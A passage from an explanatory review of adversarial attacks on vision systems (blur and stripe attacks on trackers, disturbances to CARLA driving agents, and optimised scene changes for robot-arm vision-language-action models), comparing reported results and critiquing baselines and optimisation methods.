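| 0 | 52.03 | 52.03 |
| 5 | 49.51 | 43.42 |
| 10 | 49.62 | 42.39 |
| 50 | 43.02 | 42.38 |
| 100 | 39.85 | 41.06 |
| 150 | 39.81 | 41.92 |

Stripes look far more damaging than blur after five steps, but blur is slightly more damaging after 100. On the whole dataset, MOTR's score fell from 58.63 to 45.09 under blur and to 42.81 under stripes, while the other four trackers lost about 6 to 14 points.

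All these results are simulated. Bouzidi and colleagues took the ranges of the settings from earlier work on real cameras, but they did not attack a real camera and list this as a limitation.

They also report no baseline with preset settings. The score at zero steps is the same for both attacks, so it is apparently the score on clean video, not on video with the initial stripes. The drop to 43.42 in five steps therefore combines the effect of adding stripes with the effect of moving them to better places.

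Comparing the two objectives gives a partial substitute. With stripes, switching from memory corruption to flooding changed HOTA by less than one point in all ten combinations of tracker and dataset. With blur, the difference reached 14 points on the more crowded MOT20 videos, where MOTR scored 36.17 under one objective and 50.47 under the other. The blur settings evidently matter a great deal for this tracker. Much of the damage from stripes may come from their mere presence, although the two objectives could also have produced different but equally harmful stripes.

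Timing is another obstacle to a real attack, because a camera blurs a frame while recording it, but the optimiser needs the frame before it can choose the blur and takes about three seconds per frame. Bouzidi and colleagues suggest computing perturbations in advance, but they tested transfer between trackers, not between scenes. An attacker who had to fix the blur beforehand would need settings that work on many frames, and would therefore have to average over frames during optimisation, as in EOT.

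### Blur and stripes without optimisation

Preset disturbances can do serious harm without any search. In *AD²* (February 2026), Sahu, Hazra and colleagues applied blur and coloured stripes to the cameras of two driving systems, Transfuser and Interfuser, in the CARLA simulator. The driving score multiplies the percentage of the route completed by a penalty for each offence, such as 0.6 for hitting another vehicle. The table gives the scores under blur.

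| Frames blurred | Transfuser | Interfuser |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 74.24 |
| Every 11th | 36.0 | 70.0 |
| Every 4th | 18.0 | 26.13 |
| All | 0.13 | 1.47 |

The results for stripes are erratic. With stripes in every frame, Transfuser scored 12.96 at low severity and 69.89 at medium severity. Interfuser scored 100 in three of nine striped conditions, better than in its clean run, where it drove so cautiously that it ran out of time. Sahu and colleagues suggest that the position of the stripes, which varied between runs, determined whether they covered something important. If so, stripe placement would be worth optimising, although the FADE results hint otherwise. But chance could produce the same pattern, because the tests used a single route and give one score per condition, and one extra collision with a vehicle cuts the score by 40%.

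Blur looks more destructive here than in FADE, but this does not show that preset blur is more effective than optimised blur, because the tasks and scores differ and FADE disturbed only three frames at a time.

In an older paper, *Learning to Adversarially Blur Visual Object Tracking*, Guo, Cheng and colleagues (2021) tested ordinary and optimised motion blur on SiamRPN++, which tracks a single object. They estimated the motion between two frames, generated 17 intermediate images and averaged them. Equal weights give ordinary blur, while the attack adjusts the weights with ten sign-gradient steps. The success rate, which measures how well the predicted box overlaps the true one, was 66.5 on clean video, 65.3 with ordinary blur and 35.3 with optimised blur.

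Someone who can only shake a camera could not reproduce most of that 30-point gap, because the attack sets separate weights for every pixel. Optimising only the weights that control motion gave a success rate of 51.5, though even these weights can move neighbouring pixels differently. Optimising only the weights that control how much each intermediate image contributes gave 40.9, but Guo and colleagues note that this introduced visible artefacts.

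By the inequality for fixed parameters, the optimal attack setting in a range is at least as damaging as any preset within it. The size of the gap depends on the preset, so comparison with a very mild one can make even a weak optimiser look effective. Random settings from the same range are a better baseline because they show the effect of a typical disturbance.

### Random and optimised scenes for robot arms

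In *Eva-VLA*, Liu, Ruan and colleagues (2025) made this comparison for vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into movements of a robot arm. They varied one feature of the scene at a time in LIBERO, a simulated set of household tasks. They rotated an object (three angles), moved and adjusted a light (two coordinates, a radius and a brightness), or placed an ordinary picture, such as a barcode, on the table (two coordinates).

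Liu and colleagues searched with CMA-ES, an evolutionary method that needs no gradients, because the simulator is not differentiable. CMA-ES represents promising settings by a bell-shaped distribution. In each of 50 rounds, they drew ten candidates from it, ran the robot with each, and shifted and reshaped the distribution towards the most damaging ones. A candidate scored higher the more the robot's movements differed from those in the clean scene, with a large bonus if the task failed.

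The table gives average failure rates over four groups of tasks. In each pair, the first figure is for random settings and the second for optimised ones.

| Model | Clean | Rotated object | Light | Picture on table |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 23.5% | 56.0% / 83.0% | 38.0% / 63.0% | 33.0% / 71.0% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 4.7% | 42.0% / 68.0% | 26.0% / 48.0% | 21.0% / 56.0% |
| UniVLA | 7.3% | 49.5% / 88.0% | 12.5% / 34.5% | 14.3% / 63.8% |
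| π0.5 | 4.0% | 35.0% / 86.0% | 5.0% / 12.0% | 12.0% / 46.0% |

The increase in failures from clean to random settings measures how sensitive a model is to ordinary variation, and the further increase under optimised settings measures how much worse the rare bad settings are. For OpenVLA, random rotation accounts for slightly more than half of the total increase. For π0.5, random rotation adds 31 points and optimisation adds another 51, so a test with random rotations alone would make this model look much safer than it is. Random lighting changes barely affect π0.5, and even optimisation finds few lighting settings that cause failure.

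The second step also depends on how many settings the search could try. CMA-ES tried about 500 candidates in the optimised condition, whereas the random condition involved no selection. Liu and colleagues do not report a random search with the same budget. A fair comparison would try 500 random settings, keep the most damaging, and test those in new trials, since a setting may cause a failure once by luck. Without that comparison, the results show that damaging settings exist but not that CMA-ES is needed to find them.

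The failures seem to depend on specific settings. On one group of tasks, optimised rotations made π0.5 fail 98.0% of the time. When Liu and colleagues made the distribution of rotations ten times wider around the same centre, the failure rate fell to 18.0%, the same as for random rotations.

Unlike pixel noise, rotation can change the task itself. A cup on its side needs a different grasp, so a failure does not prove that the robot misjudged what it saw. Training π0.5 on such scenes reduced its failure rate in the worst cases from 85.8% to 56.8%. Many of the tasks were therefore still possible, but some of the remaining failures may come from scenes that no controller could handle. Liu and colleagues also produced failures on a real arm with all three kinds of change.

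### Why three settings can take a hundred steps

The step size may be one reason that blur with three settings needed 100 steps when digital PGD often succeeds in ten. Bouzidi and colleagues used a step of 8/255, or about 0.031, for every setting, without giving units. Five such steps move a setting by 0.16, and a hundred move it by 3.1. They cap the blur at 3% of the image width. If the amplitudes are in pixels, reaching that cap in a 1,920-pixel frame would take over 1,800 steps. If the simulation measures position on a scale from −1 to 1 across the image, as image-shifting software often does, two steps would be enough. A phase in radians would need 200 steps for a full turn. Scaling each setting by its own range before taking the sign step would remove this problem.

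If the result was flat between 100 and 150 steps because the search had reached the edge of the range or a local maximum, small steps can't be the whole explanation. The search is more likely to get stuck at a local maximum when there are few variables. On an image with many thousands of pixels, some direction usually still raises the loss, but with three settings there are far fewer directions to try. For example, if the loss has a small peak at a rotation of 5° and a much higher one at −20°, PGD starting from 0° climbs the small peak and stays there.

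Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017), in *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, found that this happens often. They rotated images by up to 30° and shifted them by up to about 10% in each direction, so the attack again had three settings. PGD took 200 steps, each 1% of a setting's range, which is enough to cross the range twice. The table shows the accuracy of ordinary networks on three datasets.

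| Choice of settings | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 99.31% | 92.62% | 75.96% |
| One random draw | 94.23% | 60.93% | 63.39% |
| PGD, 200 steps | 79.84% | 62.69% | 63.12% |
| Worst of 10 random draws | 73.32% | 20.13% | 47.83% |
| Grid of 775 combinations | 26.02% | 2.80% | 31.42% |

On CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, 200 steps of PGD did about as well as one random choice of rotation and shift, and ten random choices did far better with much less computation. When Engstrom and colleagues plotted the loss against rotation and shift, they found many low peaks, as well as large flat areas on MNIST. *Invariance-inducing regularization using worst-case transformations suffices to boost accuracy and spatial robustness* (2019) confirms that a grid search finds more adversarial rotations and shifts than PGD.

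The loss may vary more smoothly with blur than with rotation, and PGD clearly made progress in FADE. But the attack always started from the smallest blur, without random restarts, so its final HOTA of about 39.8 may not be the lowest that the simulated blur can cause. A grid search could test this. The phase probably matters little, because the average over a full cycle is nearly the same wherever the cycle starts, so the grid would only need to cover the two amplitudes. Trying 20 values of each would take 400 forward passes per frame, compared with 100 forward and 100 backward passes for the PGD attack.
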